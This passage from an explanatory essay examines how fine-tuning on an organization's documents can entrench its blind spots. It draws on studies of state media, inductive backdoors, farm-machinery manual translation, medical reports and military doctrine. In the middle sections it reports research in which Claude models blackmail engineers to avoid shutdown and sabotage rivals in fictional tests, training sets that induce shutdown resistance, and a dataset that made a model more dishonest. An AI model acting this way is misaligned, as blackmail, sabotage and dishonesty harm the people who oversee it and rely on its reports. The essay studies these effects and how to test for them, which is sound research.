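Waight and colleagues argue that companies, interest groups and religious denominations could influence models in the same way. They expect the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, phrases its key ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in the training data and that few outsiders write in. An archive full of jargon comes close to meeting all three conditions. If an organization's jargon works like a small language, a hospital manager who asks about "Q3 bed-flow posture" could get the organization's view, while one who asks in plain English whether the hospital will cope in July could get a more independent answer. This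 is speculation, but it would be easy to test by asking the same question both ways.

### When other voices leave the archive

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extended the count of state media well beyond China. Their dataset, from October 2026, holds 118 million articles in 114 languages, all from FineWeb, a widely used family of collections of training data. State media supply 17.8% of FineWeb's Uyghur pages and 7.8% of its Belarusian pages, but well under 1% of its English pages.

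Among state media pages in English, the share from outlets whose governments control the editorial line rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The researchers applied 2025 labels to every year; with 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%. The last and steepest part of the rise occurred mainly because independent broadcasters began to block the software that collects web pages, and the number of their pages fell several-fold. Increased publishing by controlled outlets contributed little.

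An archive can become slanted in the same way. Suppose the hospital's lawyers keep complaint files and staff grievances out of the training data for good privacy reasons but release every policy and annual report. The remaining text would be more uniformly favorable to how the hospital runs, even though nobody had written anything new.

Li and colleagues used their dataset for retrieval rather than training. They asked four models which country a disputed territory belongs to and gave them state media articles. Articles from one claimant moved the answers toward that country's position, so retrieval can also pass on a slant. With articles from all the claimants, the answers were more consistent across languages but matched Wikipedia less often.

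### Partisan text

In 2023, Feng and colleagues gave language models further training on partisan political text. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the models reflected the politics of that text, and the bias carried over into how they detected hate speech and misinformation. Those are sorting tasks in which nobody asks the model for an opinion. The hospital's equivalent would be a model that ranks incoming complaints by seriousness. If it had learned to underrate complaints, it could do harm without the bias appearing in any sentence a manager reads. Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that even a small number of slanted question-and-answer pairs could shift a model's positions, including on topics outside the training examples.

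Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) later studied the politics of general models before anyone tunes them. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, they sampled the training collections of three open model families and classified the documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by ratios of 1.7:1 to 6.3:1. The researchers also compared the positions of the collections and the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The positions correlated strongly ($r = 0.88$), and most models that had only been pretrained already showed this match.

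This is a correlation across eight issues, so it can't show that the documents caused the positions. But it complicates using the general model as a baseline for measuring entrenchment, because a tuned model that disagrees with the general model more often may have become either more slanted or less slanted.

### Old words and old manuals

Fine-tuning can also give a model the outlook of an earlier period. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, from December 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to use outdated names for birds, and the models then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. Marks and colleagues mention one answer that gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. They explain this the same way they explain the results with insecure code. Someone who uses the old bird names probably lived when those names were current,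 and would also give the number of states at that time.

Old manuals are full of similar clues, such as discontinued drugs, closed departments and retired equipment. A model trained on the hospital's 1998 manual might also pick up expectations about staffing, technology and weather that were common in 1998. Its answers could then fail to account for heatwaves in July, even if the manual never named a busy season, because a planner in 1998 would have overlooked them.

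How the engineer prepares the manual may affect how far its outlook spreads. If a raw page is headed "Revised March 1998", the model can attribute the old vocabulary to the page's date. If the engineer turns the page into question-and-answer pairs and drops the date, the assistant itself appears to talk that way, as it did in the bird experiment. Under the persona account, the pairs should cause more spread. But keeping the date may not help much, because warning notices on synthetic documents did little to stop models from learning plausible false claims.

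### How common and how predictable such effects are

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (November 2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues used automatic search to look for many more cases like the bird names. They chose eight behaviors, including talking like a person from the 19th century, resisting shutdown and promoting academic careers. Their software wrote, rewrote or selected small sets of about 150 questions and answers to find sets that seemed ordinary but made a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, show one of the behaviors more often.

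The search produced 6,575 such sets. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it reacted to criticism with repeated apologies. When the researchers trained five other models on each set, 72% of the sets had the same effect on all five. For the 19th-century behavior, the figure was 85%. Effects that were hard to guess carried over to other models less reliably.

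People were poor at predicting what a set would do. The researchers showed some of the sets to 21 machine-learning specialists, who picked a behavior that the set caused in 63% of trials. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many sets caused several of the eight behaviors. A version of GPT-5.6 scored 86%, but this overstates how well it predicted the effects. It picked the behavior the set was built for in 57% of trials, and most of its other correct answers were "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the sets happened to cause. An experienced employee who reads through an organization's archive before training therefore can't be relied on to foresee the side effects.

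These results don't show how often an ordinary archive has such effects. The researchers searched for sets that worked, so the number they found depends on how long and how well they searched. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same set again. The sets were also synthetic and far smaller than a real archive.

This kind of spread has been found at least once without anyone looking for it. Ye and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7 had made the model more dishonest. The effect was discovered only after release. One case can't show how often this happens, but the dataset was ordinary workplace material, and Anthropic tests its models heavily.

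### Why some training stays narrow

Training also often fails to spread when people want it to. Kutasov and colleagues tried to reduce misbehavior by Claude models in fictional tests, where a model acting on its own might blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down or sabotage a rival's work. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, but misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%.

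Training on the same kind of scenario, but with answers in which the assistant also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation, lowered the rate to about 3%. More of this data lowered it to about 1%, but models trained this way still did worse on a broader audit than the best alternative. That alternative used a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. It matched the result on the original tests with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, although the assistant in these conversations never faced such a dilemma itself.

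The effects of training on documents also carried over to other situations. The team trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, together with stories about AI systems acting well. In one experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results.

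These successes took a lot of work. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data, and the advice conversations depended heavily on one step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%. They also warn that training on cases close to a test can make misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The broad effects in the side-effects study also took a long search to produce. An archive that nobody has optimized to spread an outlook may spread it less, though the state media experiment shows that the effect can still be substantial.

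Researchers only partly understand why an outlook sometimes spreads broadly and sometimes narrowly. One plausible factor is how many kinds of author could have written the examples. An assistant that turns down a chance to cheat might be honest, or it might not have noticed the chance. If it explains why it declined, it must have noticed. Old bird names also fit only a few kinds of author. If this is right, the outlook in military doctrine, which sets out how officers should think, would spread further than the outlook in a maintenance manual that only lists steps, but no experiment described here compared the two.

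Variety in the training text also helps an outlook spread. Kutasov and colleagues got better results on their tests just by adding descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to their training conversations, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. An archive that expresses one attitude in budgets, incident reports and staff newsletters may therefore have a wider effect than the same amount of text from a single department.

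How much of a slant appears also depends on the setting of the question. Chinese prompts brought out more of the state media's slant than English ones, and Claude misbehaved more in one of the fictional tests when the AI in the story had a different name. A model could therefore give reassuring answers to a few plainly worded questions and still show a slant in daily work.

A model's earlier training also affects the values it has after fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of intended values, then gave them identical fine-tuning, and the models ended up with different values. Two hospitals could therefore fine-tune different general models on the same archive and get models with different outlooks.

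## An experiment in which training on a company's manuals hid errors

Operator manuals are easier to test than political outlooks, because a researcher can change one word in an instruction and see whether the change survives. Oksanen (2026) did this in *INVAR-Agri* with manuals from the farm-machinery maker Kverneland Group. The manuals cover tasks such as hitching a machine to a tractor, tightening bolts and driving on public roads, and each one exists in 16 to 26 languages.

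An international standard recommends that people who are fluent in both languages and know the product review each translation. Manufacturers rarely have such a reviewer for every language. A language model could help a single expert who reads only English check all the versions. Oksanen tested whether training the model on the company's manuals makes it better or worse at this.

The general model was EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct, an open European model with 1.7 billion weights, which is very small by current standards. Oksanen trained it on 10 manuals and tested it on two others, one for rakes and one for seed drills. Manufacturers normally reuse text from older manuals, so 69% of the passages in one test manual and 42% in the other appeared word for word in the training manuals.

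The tests used 5,332 planted errors in 24 languages. Each error changed a single detail in a translated passage and left the English version unchanged. Simple rules altered the numbers and units, and a second language model altered the words. Automatic checks then threw out changes that didn't match the intended error.

### The two tasks

In the first task, the model translates a passage from, say, the Estonian manual back into English without seeing the company's official English text. A reader then compares the two English texts, and a difference suggests an error in the Estonian. This works only if the model reproduces the error in its translation. Oksanen trained the model for this task on 198,030 pairs, each with a translated passage as the question and the official English text as the answer.

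Software, in place of a human reader, searched each back-translation for the planted word or value and counted the error as visible only if the planted text appeared. The model could fail by restoring the original instruction or by garbling the passage so that neither version appeared.

In the second task, the model reads the English and the translation together and answers either "Same meaning." or "Check:" followed by a description of the difference. Oksanen trained a separate copy of the general model for this on 17,295 examples, 9,032 of which contained an error. The training errors differed somewhat from the test errors. For example, numbers were doubled or halved in the training set, while in the test set they were made ten times larger or smaller or had one digit changed.

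Oksanen trained each tuned model three times with different random starting points and averaged the results:

| Planted change | Example | Errors | Visible in back-translation, general → tuned | Detected by checker, general → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 30 hours becomes 300 hours | 1,094 | 97% → 93% | 26% → 85% |
| Unit | 85 Nm becomes 85 N | 383 | 100% → 88% | 15% → 62% |
| Opposite word | "Switch off" becomes "switch on" | 1,098 | 70% → 60% | 17% → 93% |
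| Weaker obligation | "Must" becomes "should" | 756 | 94% → 30% | 20% → 96% |
| Lost negation | "Must not" becomes "may" | 988 | 85% → 66% | 28% → 98% |
| Lost condition | "After cleaning" disappears | 1,013 | 54% → 56% | 3% → 97% |

The software was unreliable at judging lost conditions in back-translations, so Oksanen doesn't interpret that result. For the other five types of error together, training lowered the share that were visible in the first task from 87% to 67% and raised detection in the second task from 22% to 90%.

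The loss was largest for weakened obligations. The tuned back-translator garbled only 8% of them. In 62% of cases, it restored the original obligation, so the reader would have seen a fluent instruction that matched the official English. The loss occurred in all 24 languages, ranging from 10 to 85 percentage points.

Oksanen also read 117 back-translations without knowing which model had produced them. The weakened obligation was visible in all nine of the general model's examples and in none of the tuned model's nine. Oksanen also tried an automatic judge called Clef, a model that gives a probability for each allowed answer. It treated most pairs of "must" and "should" as having the same meaning, so by this measure training had hardly changed the back-translator.

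The prompt had told the model not to "correct, complete or improve the content", but such an instruction may only partly prevent corrections. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), two small general models copied text from images of pages with scrambled or altered words. Telling them not to correct anything reduced the added copying errors by roughly 30–50%.

### Better translation scores, fewer visible errors

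The tuned back-translator looked better on the test manuals without planted errors. Its chrF score, which measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference text, rose from 50.9 to 70.7 out of 100. COMET, a score from a trained model, rose from 80.0 to 84.9.

Both scores use the official English as the reference, so a model could get a perfect chrF score by ignoring the Estonian and reciting the English manual from memory. It would then reveal no errors. The tuned model had moved some way toward this, reproducing the official English word for word in 21.1% of passages, compared with 1.3% for the general model.

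Most of the gain came from passages that closely resembled the training text, where chrF rose from 52.6 to 83.0. On new passages it rose only from 48.5 to 50.6. Clef judged that 80.5% of the general model's back-translations of new passages had the same meaning as the English, compared with 67.8% of the tuned model's. Oksanen had also used chrF to choose which version of the tuned model to keep, as an ordinary translation project might, and this favored versions that restored the expected English.

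More intensive training hid more errors. The main training runs showed each English passage once per pass, with a different language each time. An earlier run had used every language in every pass, so the same English sentence typically came up about 20 times, and the model memorized the answers. The models from that run showed 55% of all planted errors and 17% of weakened obligations. The main tuned models showed 65% of all planted errors, and the general model showed 81%.

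### How "must" came back

The seed drill manual contains the instruction "Used oil must be collected and disposed of." The planted error weakened "must" to "should" in the Estonian version. A faithful back-translation would have kept "should", and the English reader could have noticed the difference.

The tuned model wrote "Used oil must be collected and sent to a disposal company." The reader would find "must" in both English texts and move on, but an Estonian farmer would take the collection of used oil as a recommendation. The output differs from the official sentence, and its mention of a disposal company probably came from the Estonian wording. If so, the model processed the Estonian sentence and still changed the strength of the instruction.

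Oksanen's explanation begins with a harmless difference in style between languages. Where an English manual has "must be checked", another language may use a plain command or an infinitive. In 40% of the training pairs whose English text contained an obligation such as "must", a faithful English translation of the other text would not have contained one. Most of these pairs contained no mistake, but training still rewarded "must", so the model learned to write it in English instructions whatever the other text said.

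Repetition probably added to the effect, since each English sentence was the answer in about 20 pairs. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *NiuTrans.LMT*, found that when one English or Chinese sentence is the answer for dozens of languages, models learn to neglect the source and produce fluent but unfaithful translations. Translation quality was best when they kept about 5% of these repeated pairs and fell sharply as they added the rest. The same happened in three model families with up to about 9 billion weights, so the problem isn't limited to models as small as Oksanen's.

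The problem lowered the translation scores in Luo and colleagues' study, so an ordinary test would have caught it. But Oksanen's test manuals shared so much text with the training manuals that memorized sentences often matched the reference, which is probably why the scores rose. An organization that tests a tuned model on its own recent documents will probably get similarly misleading scores, because those documents also reuse older text.

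Before translating any test passages, Oksanen predicted that training would hide more errors in text close to the training manuals. The prediction held in all three runs. The tuned models hid 71–73% of weakened obligations in familiar text and 37–49% in new text. The general model hid 3% in new text, so memory of particular sentences can't be the whole explanation. The tuned models may also have learned a general convention about how manuals are worded, but the study didn't measure the two effects separately.

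### Restoring the usual text and reporting a departure from it

The two tasks reward different things. Let $e$ be the official English sentence, $x$ its correct translation, and $\tilde{x}$ the same translation with an error. Training the back-translator lowers

$$-\log p(e \mid x).$$

The training data never pairs $\tilde{x}$ with an English sentence that keeps the error. When the model later receives $\tilde{x}$, which differs from $x$ by a word or two, nothing in its training has discouraged it from writing $e$ again. The checker's training instead lowers

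$$-\log p(\text{same} \mid e, x) \; - \; \log p(\text{difference} \mid e, \tilde{x}).$$

A checker that misses the planted error gets the second part wrong. The back-translator is rewarded for producing the expected text, whereas the checker is rewarded for reporting that the text differs from what was expected.

Most of an organization's archive suits the first kind of training, because archives mainly hold finished documents. Suppose the invented hospital trains a model on draft plans paired with their approved versions, and its editors have always cut remarks about summer. The model would learn to cut them too. If the engineer instead trained it to list where a draft departs from past plans, the remark about heatwaves would reach a manager, who could decide whether it was right.

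This comparison goes beyond what Oksanen tested. Oksanen presumed that the company's text was right and treated each departure from it as a mistake, but when a company has a blind spot, its text is wrong and a departure may be the correction. A model that restores the usual wording would plausibly remove a correction as readily as an error. Oksanen did not test this, because the study planted only errors.

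Reporting where a translation departs from the English also can't reveal a mistake that both texts share. The checker tests whether the two agree, so it passes a faithful translation of an unsafe instruction. Oksanen suspects that some of the manuals were first written in Dutch, Norwegian or German, in which case a flagged difference could be an error in the English version.

### How far the result reaches

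Oksanen calls the study a proof of concept. It covers one small model and one manufacturer, and both test manuals describe types of machine that also appear in the training manuals. The errors were planted, and real translators may make different ones. Software replaced the English reader, so the study doesn't show how many errors a person would have missed.

The experiment can't show that the difference in rewards caused the opposite results, because the two kinds of training also used different data and different measures for choosing the best version. Oksanen left many pairs with harmless differences of style in the back-translator's data but removed them from the checker's correct examples. A fairer comparison would train both on the same pairs, including some in which the English answer keeps the error.

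The rise in detection from 22% to 90% also starts from a very weak baseline. The untrained checker flagged 19% of planted errors and 19% of unaltered passages, which is no better than guessing. When Oksanen added three examples to its prompt, it flagged nearly every passage. A stronger general model might detect many of the errors without any training, but the study didn't test one.

The trained checker was still better at the kinds of change it had practiced. It missed every change from "Nm", the unit of a tightening torque, to "N", and it caught only 4–55% of numbers that had become ten times smaller, depending on the training run. A simple program that compares numbers and units caught every planted error of these two types, but it also flagged 38% of harmless edits, such as a different way of writing thousands.

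The checker was much less reliable on real translations. It flagged 20 of 500 unaltered Finnish passages, and Oksanen read them and found that 19 were false alarms. Ten involved "tulee", a normal Finnish way to state an obligation, which the checker misread as "should". In the other nine, the checker reported a missing negation where the Finnish expressed the same meaning without one. The checker's training data included few such differences marked as harmless, because Oksanen's filter had removed many of them. A difference in style that taught the back-translator to ignore weak wording may therefore have led the checker to treat normal wording as an error.

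### Similar losses in code, medicine and law

There is a close parallel in programming, although the evidence comes from a laboratory benchmark, not a company's code. In *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took standard programming tasks and changed one piece of the logic in each, such as a constraint or the way the program transforms its data. The new description still looked much like the old one, but the old solution was now wrong.

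They then combined two measurements, the similarity of the model's new answers to the old solutions and the relative drop in accuracy:

$$\text{index} = \text{similarity} \times \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on changed tasks}}{\text{accuracy on original tasks}}\right).$$

A high index means the model does worse on the changed tasks while its answers still resemble the familiar solutions. Supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B raised its accuracy on original tasks from 25.9% to 27.6%, but also raised the index from 0.07 to 0.18. None of these test tasks were in the training set, so the model was applying learned patterns, not repeating solutions it had just seen.

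Zhang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded code for working correctly. Accuracy was 26.8% and the index stayed at 0.08. This fits the idea that training a model to imitate finished text encourages it to restore the usual form more than rewarding it for success at the task does. But the index can't show why a model failed, and a general difficulty in adapting to changed tasks could also raise it.

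Models that write medical reports usually err by finding nothing wrong. In *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026) examined four models that write reports on three-dimensional chest scans, using 25,678 real scans with their reports. The models scored well on overlap with radiologists' wording but missed most abnormalities. For the rarest quarter of the conditions tested, they reported between 0% and 8.8% of cases. One model gave the same all-normal report for 28.9% of patients, whereas the most common real report accounted for 0.8%.

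The models might have been unable to detect the abnormalities, so the researchers compared two ways of using the same image data. They trained one system only to name the conditions present and another to write a full report. On a combined measure of missed and false findings, where 1 is perfect, the naming system's score rose from 0.385 to 0.512 with better image data, while the report writer's stayed between 0.184 and 0.193. Much of the evidence was in the image data, but training on report text didn't teach the model to use it. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues suggest that next-word training rewards common phrases over faint evidence in the scan, though scarce data and the rarity of some conditions also contribute.

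*RadMatch* (2026) compared report-writing models with a fixed text that listed only normal findings, whatever the image showed. Across three collections of scans, a model made fewer significant errors than the fixed text in only 6 of 30 comparisons.

The legal evidence comes from general models, so it does not test the effect of tuning. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid one clause in each of 119 recent commercial contracts and asked six models to choose its likely content from four options. The models were right 93.6% of the time when the clause followed the usual legal or market rule, but only 59.8% when it departed from the rule. All six missed the same five clauses, each of which reversed a usual rule. One let a company pass on its license to anyone without the owner's consent.

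A language model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual, and Arbel and Hoffman treat that breakdown as suggestive. Assuming the usual rule was also a more reasonable mistake than the one in Oksanen's experiment, because the unusual clause was hidden, while Oksanen's model was shown the weakened instruction. A law firm's fine-tuned model would start with this tendency to assume the usual rule, and training on the firm's standard contracts could strengthen it, but Arbel and Hoffman did not test that.

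## What tests of specialist models measure, and how to test for blind spots

Oksanen's back-translator got better scores while it hid more errors, because the reference answers came from the same company as the training data. Many published tests of specialist models share this weakness. The test builders take the right answers from the organization's own documents, or from documents of the same kind, and count agreement with those answers as knowledge. A high score then shows that a model has learned the organization's doctrine, but not whether it would notice where the doctrine is wrong.

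### What training on military documents adds

In 2022, analysts at the US Army's Research and Analysis Center used a small general model to summarize documents during a large equipment experiment. It handled many of them well but struggled with Army jargon and technical descriptions. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes how the center built a family of tuned models called TRACLM in response. For the third version, the team downloaded over 4,300 unclassified Army publications, about 82 million tokens, and used another language model to turn them into about 500,000 question-and-answer pairs. They added about 300,000 general pairs and trained Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on the combined set.

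TRACLM correctly answered 69.9% of 577 multiple-choice questions from courses at the US Military Academy and the Army's staff college, compared with 60.8% for Mistral 7B Instruct, a general assistant from the same model family. But Llama 3 8B Instruct, a slightly larger general model from Meta, got 72.9% without any of the center's training. Its lead over TRACLM is about 17 questions and could be due to chance. Even so, an organization could have gained as much by switching to a newer general model.

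*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger and more recent project that began with 8,119 publications from the US military services and the Department of War. The team removed near-duplicates and the 15% of passages that scored lowest for quality, which left about 107 million tokens. They then put Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model that had only been pretrained, through continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Its accuracy on 973 multiple-choice questions rose from 72.0% to 86.0%. On open questions, which another language model graded out of 100, its average score rose from 56.0 to 64.5.

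Some of that gain probably came from learning how to answer questions in general. The developer's assistant version of the same model scored 77.3% on the multiple-choice test, so the defense material may have added closer to 9 points than 14. GPT-5, with none of this training, scored 92.2%. Its lead may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used GPT-5 to screen the questions for quality.

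In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) at the company EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records made from military documents and websites. They compared the result with GPT-5 on four military tests, each at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner 20B was significantly better in three of the 12 comparisons and significantly worse in two. The other seven showed no significant difference, but that may only mean the tests were too small to detect one. On the 142-question cyber operations test, for example, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5 at medium effort, and the difference was still not significant. The main results also leave out gpt-oss-20b's own scores on the military questions, so they don't show how much the training added.

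Hospitals have a different reason to adapt a model. A doctor who needs a patient's history may have hundreds of old notes to read. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) uses this example in comparing a model trained on a hospital's own notes with one trained mostly on ordinary text. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether ClinicLLM, a model trained only on one health system's notes, worked equally well across that system's hospitals, patient groups and types of note. Such comparisons can expose one kind of blind spot, a group of patients whom the notes describe badly, but they are apparently not the norm. *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (Wornow, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 80 models trained on medical records or medical text and found that researchers mostly evaluated them on tasks that reveal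 little about their usefulness to a health system.

### Where the right answers come from

Park and colleagues built their test from 1,200 passages of doctrine and official defense news that they had kept out of the training data. A language model wrote questions about each passage, then wrote reference answers under instructions to treat the passage as the primary evidence. GPT-5 checked whether the passage supported each answer. It was instructed not to use outside knowledge, so a false answer could pass if the passage supported it.

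Five practitioners from a defense company then reviewed 400 of the questions, and one of their criteria was freedom from factual errors. But a reviewer could accept a question that failed one criterion, and people who work with doctrine may share its assumptions. The test was meant to measure how well a model knows doctrine, so none of this is a fault, but a model that correctly disputed the doctrine would lose marks. In the hospital, the equivalent question would be which season needs the most beds, with "winter" as the official answer, and a model that picked summer because of heatwaves would be marked wrong.

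One published example shows how replies that express doubt are graded. The question was why Secretary Hegseth thinks a "blemish-free record" harms the military. The general model Qwen3-8B replied that it knew of no such position, named Lloyd Austin as the relevant secretary, and discussed leadership in general. It got a low score, while the tuned model gave the expected answer and got full marks. The low score was fair, because Hegseth did hold the office and the general model was out of date. But the grader compared each reply with the reference answer, so it would probably have penalized a correct objection in much the same way.

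The Army's tests include some tasks that reward familiarity even more directly. In one, the model chooses the word missing from a military sentence, and in another it decides whether one sentence follows another. TRACLM beat Mistral 7B Instruct by 12.0 and 10.5 points on these, compared with 9.1 points on the exam questions. It did no better than Mistral at judging whether two sentences had the same meaning. This resembles the farm-machinery case, where training on manuals made the model better at supplying the usual text. The Army scores can't show whether TRACLM also hid errors.

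People can also be too generous with familiar answers. Ruiz and Sell asked TRACLM for the Army's eight principles of sustainment, meaning supply and support. It listed anticipation, awareness, responsiveness, simplicity, economy, survivability, continuity and improvisation, which they describe as "perfect recall". But awareness is not one of the principles. TRACLM left out integration, the first principle in the U.S. Army's main manual on the subject, *ADP 4-0 Sustainment* (2019). The U.S. Army's web article *The 8 Principles of Sustainment* gives the same list as the manual. This is an ordinary factual error, not entrenchment, but it matters for testing because the wrong word sounded enough like doctrine that two specialists writing about the model's accuracy missed it.

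Listing all eight principles correctly would not have shown much judgment either. Solseth and Coryell (2018), in *A CRISIS Exists*, an article on the Army's website, offer a mnemonic for them but complain that the principles "often add little to the planning effort" when staff use them as guidance. A model can get full marks on a recall question by listing the principles, without knowing of this complaint.

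### The case for adaptation

The best argument for training on doctrine is that a reviewer has to understand a plan before finding fault with it. Ruiz and Sell next asked which principle matters most for getting "Class III" and "Class V" supplies to an advancing armored brigade. TRACLM correctly interpreted these as fuel and ammunition. Zephyr 7B, a general model built on the same base, interpreted them as consumables and repair parts. Its objections to a resupply plan would be useless, however sceptical it was.

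GPT-5's score of 92.2% suggests that a leading general model already knows most public doctrine, and the public models of late 2026 are stronger still. Training is more useful when the documents are private, or when the model must be small enough to run on a laptop in the field. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that an enemy can destroy a data center or cut the connection to it, and that security rules keep classified data off public networks.

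Retrieval, the obvious alternative to fine-tuning, helped less than training in Park and colleagues' comparison. Giving Qwen3-8B three retrieved passages per question raised its multiple-choice accuracy from 77.3% to 80.9%, compared with 86.0% for the tuned model. Retrieval also raised the time per question from about 0.4 to 3.9 seconds. However, the researchers had removed the questions' source passages from the search index. This kept the comparison fair, since the tuned model had not seen those passages either. A real office would leave them in, so retrieval would probably do better there.

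Supporters can also argue that doctrine preserves lessons learned through painful experience. A model that wasn't trained on it might recommend mistakes the Army has already made. In the foreword to *ADP 4-0*, Major General Rodney Fogg wrote that the manual captures the most critical lessons from "a decade of continuous, small scale, land combat". But he went on to call large-scale war against an equally strong opponent "a distinct possibility", and some lessons from the smaller wars may not apply there. None of these test scores measure whether a model can identify which lessons still hold.

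The last argument is that training on doctrine leaves a model's general abilities largely intact, and the figures mostly support it. FitzGerald and colleagues compared EdgeRunner 20B with gpt-oss-20b on six general tests at three reasoning levels and found one significant drop in 18 comparisons, in school mathematics at low effort. Park and colleagues report that their model's general average rose from 63.95 to 64.69, but the second figure includes an instruction-following test that they didn't report for the starting model. On the five tests reported for both models, the average fell slightly, to 63.44.

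When Park and colleagues left general examples out of supervised fine-tuning, the general average at that stage was 56.0 instead of 61.7. With replay, the losses were small.

But these tests cover subjects like school science, arithmetic and university-level knowledge, and a model can keep all of that while it stops raising a particular doubt. Sutradhar and Roger's models had learned false claims, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed. The most relevant general test is TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Park and colleagues' model scored 51.0 before continued pretraining, 48.6 after it and 52.3 at the end. That is mildly reassuring about public myths, but the test would not include a belief held only inside one organization.

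### Planting flaws in memos

A test for entrenchment needs questions whose right answer contradicts the organization's documents. Suppose the hospital commissions 200 planning memos for the test, each with one planted flaw that follows from an assumption known to be false. The July staffing plan could be one of them. People outside the planning department should choose the assumptions, perhaps from accident investigations or interviews with former staff, because the planners may not recognize their own. The general model and the tuned model then review every memo under the same instructions, and judges who don't know which model wrote a review record whether it pointed out the flaw.

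Here is an invented result:

| | Tuned model caught the flaw | Tuned model missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model caught the flaw | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| General model missed it | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The general model caught 70% of the flaws and the tuned model 55%. To check whether chance could explain the gap, a tester can use McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores the 90 memos that both models got right and the 40 that both got wrong, because those can't favor either model. That leaves 70 memos on which they disagreed. If training had made no difference, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and about 35 would go each way. The statistic measures how far the real split is from that:

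$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(50-20)^2}{50+20} = \frac{900}{70} \approx 12.9,$$

where $b$ is the number of flaws that only the general model caught and $c$ the number that only the tuned model caught. Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about one time in 20, and a value as high as 12.9 about one time in 3,000. The gap of 15 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way.

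The totals alone are not enough for this calculation. If the models had disagreed on 150 memos, split 90 to 60, they would still have caught 140 and 110 flaws, but the statistic would be only 6.0. Anyone who publishes such a comparison should therefore report all four counts.

The test also assumes that the memos are independent. If 120 of them depend on the winter assumption, the hospital has mostly tested one belief 120 times and learned little about its other beliefs. It would be better to test many assumptions with a few memos each and report the results for each assumption. The engineer should also train the tuned model more than once, as Oksanen did, because a single training run could be unusually good or bad.

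The 20 flaws that only the tuned model caught are worth reading closely. If most are breaches of internal rules that the general model had no way to know, they support the case for adaptation, and the hospital might want both models to review its plans. The tuned model may have missed the 50 flaws that only the general model caught because it absorbed the hospital's assumptions, or because training made it a worse reviewer of everything. To find out which, the tester can add memos with flaws unrelated to the hospital's beliefs, such as a column of figures that doesn't add up. If the tuned model catches those as often as the general model does, the loss is specific to the assumptions.

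The planted flaws should include things that a memo leaves out, because many blind spots are omissions, and omissions seem to be the hardest flaws to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to leading general models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake.

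No published study appears to have run this full test on an organization's real assumptions. The manuals study comes closest, but Oksanen treated the company's text as correct. Slocum and colleagues' critique test used beliefs the researchers had implanted.

### Counting false alarms

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so some of the systems that caught the most errors may also have raised the most mistaken objections. A model that objected to every memo would catch all 200 flaws but would be useless. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, avoids this problem by including correct cases alongside the planted errors. Half of its cases contain an error, but real errors are rare, so a larger share of alarms would be false in practice. If only 1% of the calculations in a clinic were wrong, at most 9% of the alarms from seven of the tested models would point to a real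 error.

The hospital should therefore add 200 sound memos. Suppose the general model raises a doubt about the plan in 40 of them, or 20%, and the tuned model in 14, or 7%. A simple combined measure, called Youden's J, subtracts the false-alarm rate from the detection rate:

$$J_G = 0.70 - 0.20 = 0.50, \qquad J_T = 0.55 - 0.07 = 0.48.$$

By this measure, the two models are almost equally good at telling flawed memos from sound ones. The tuned model mostly objects less often. This still counts as entrenchment, but it may be easier to correct than a lost ability. The hospital could ask the model to name the weakest assumption in every plan, then run the test again.

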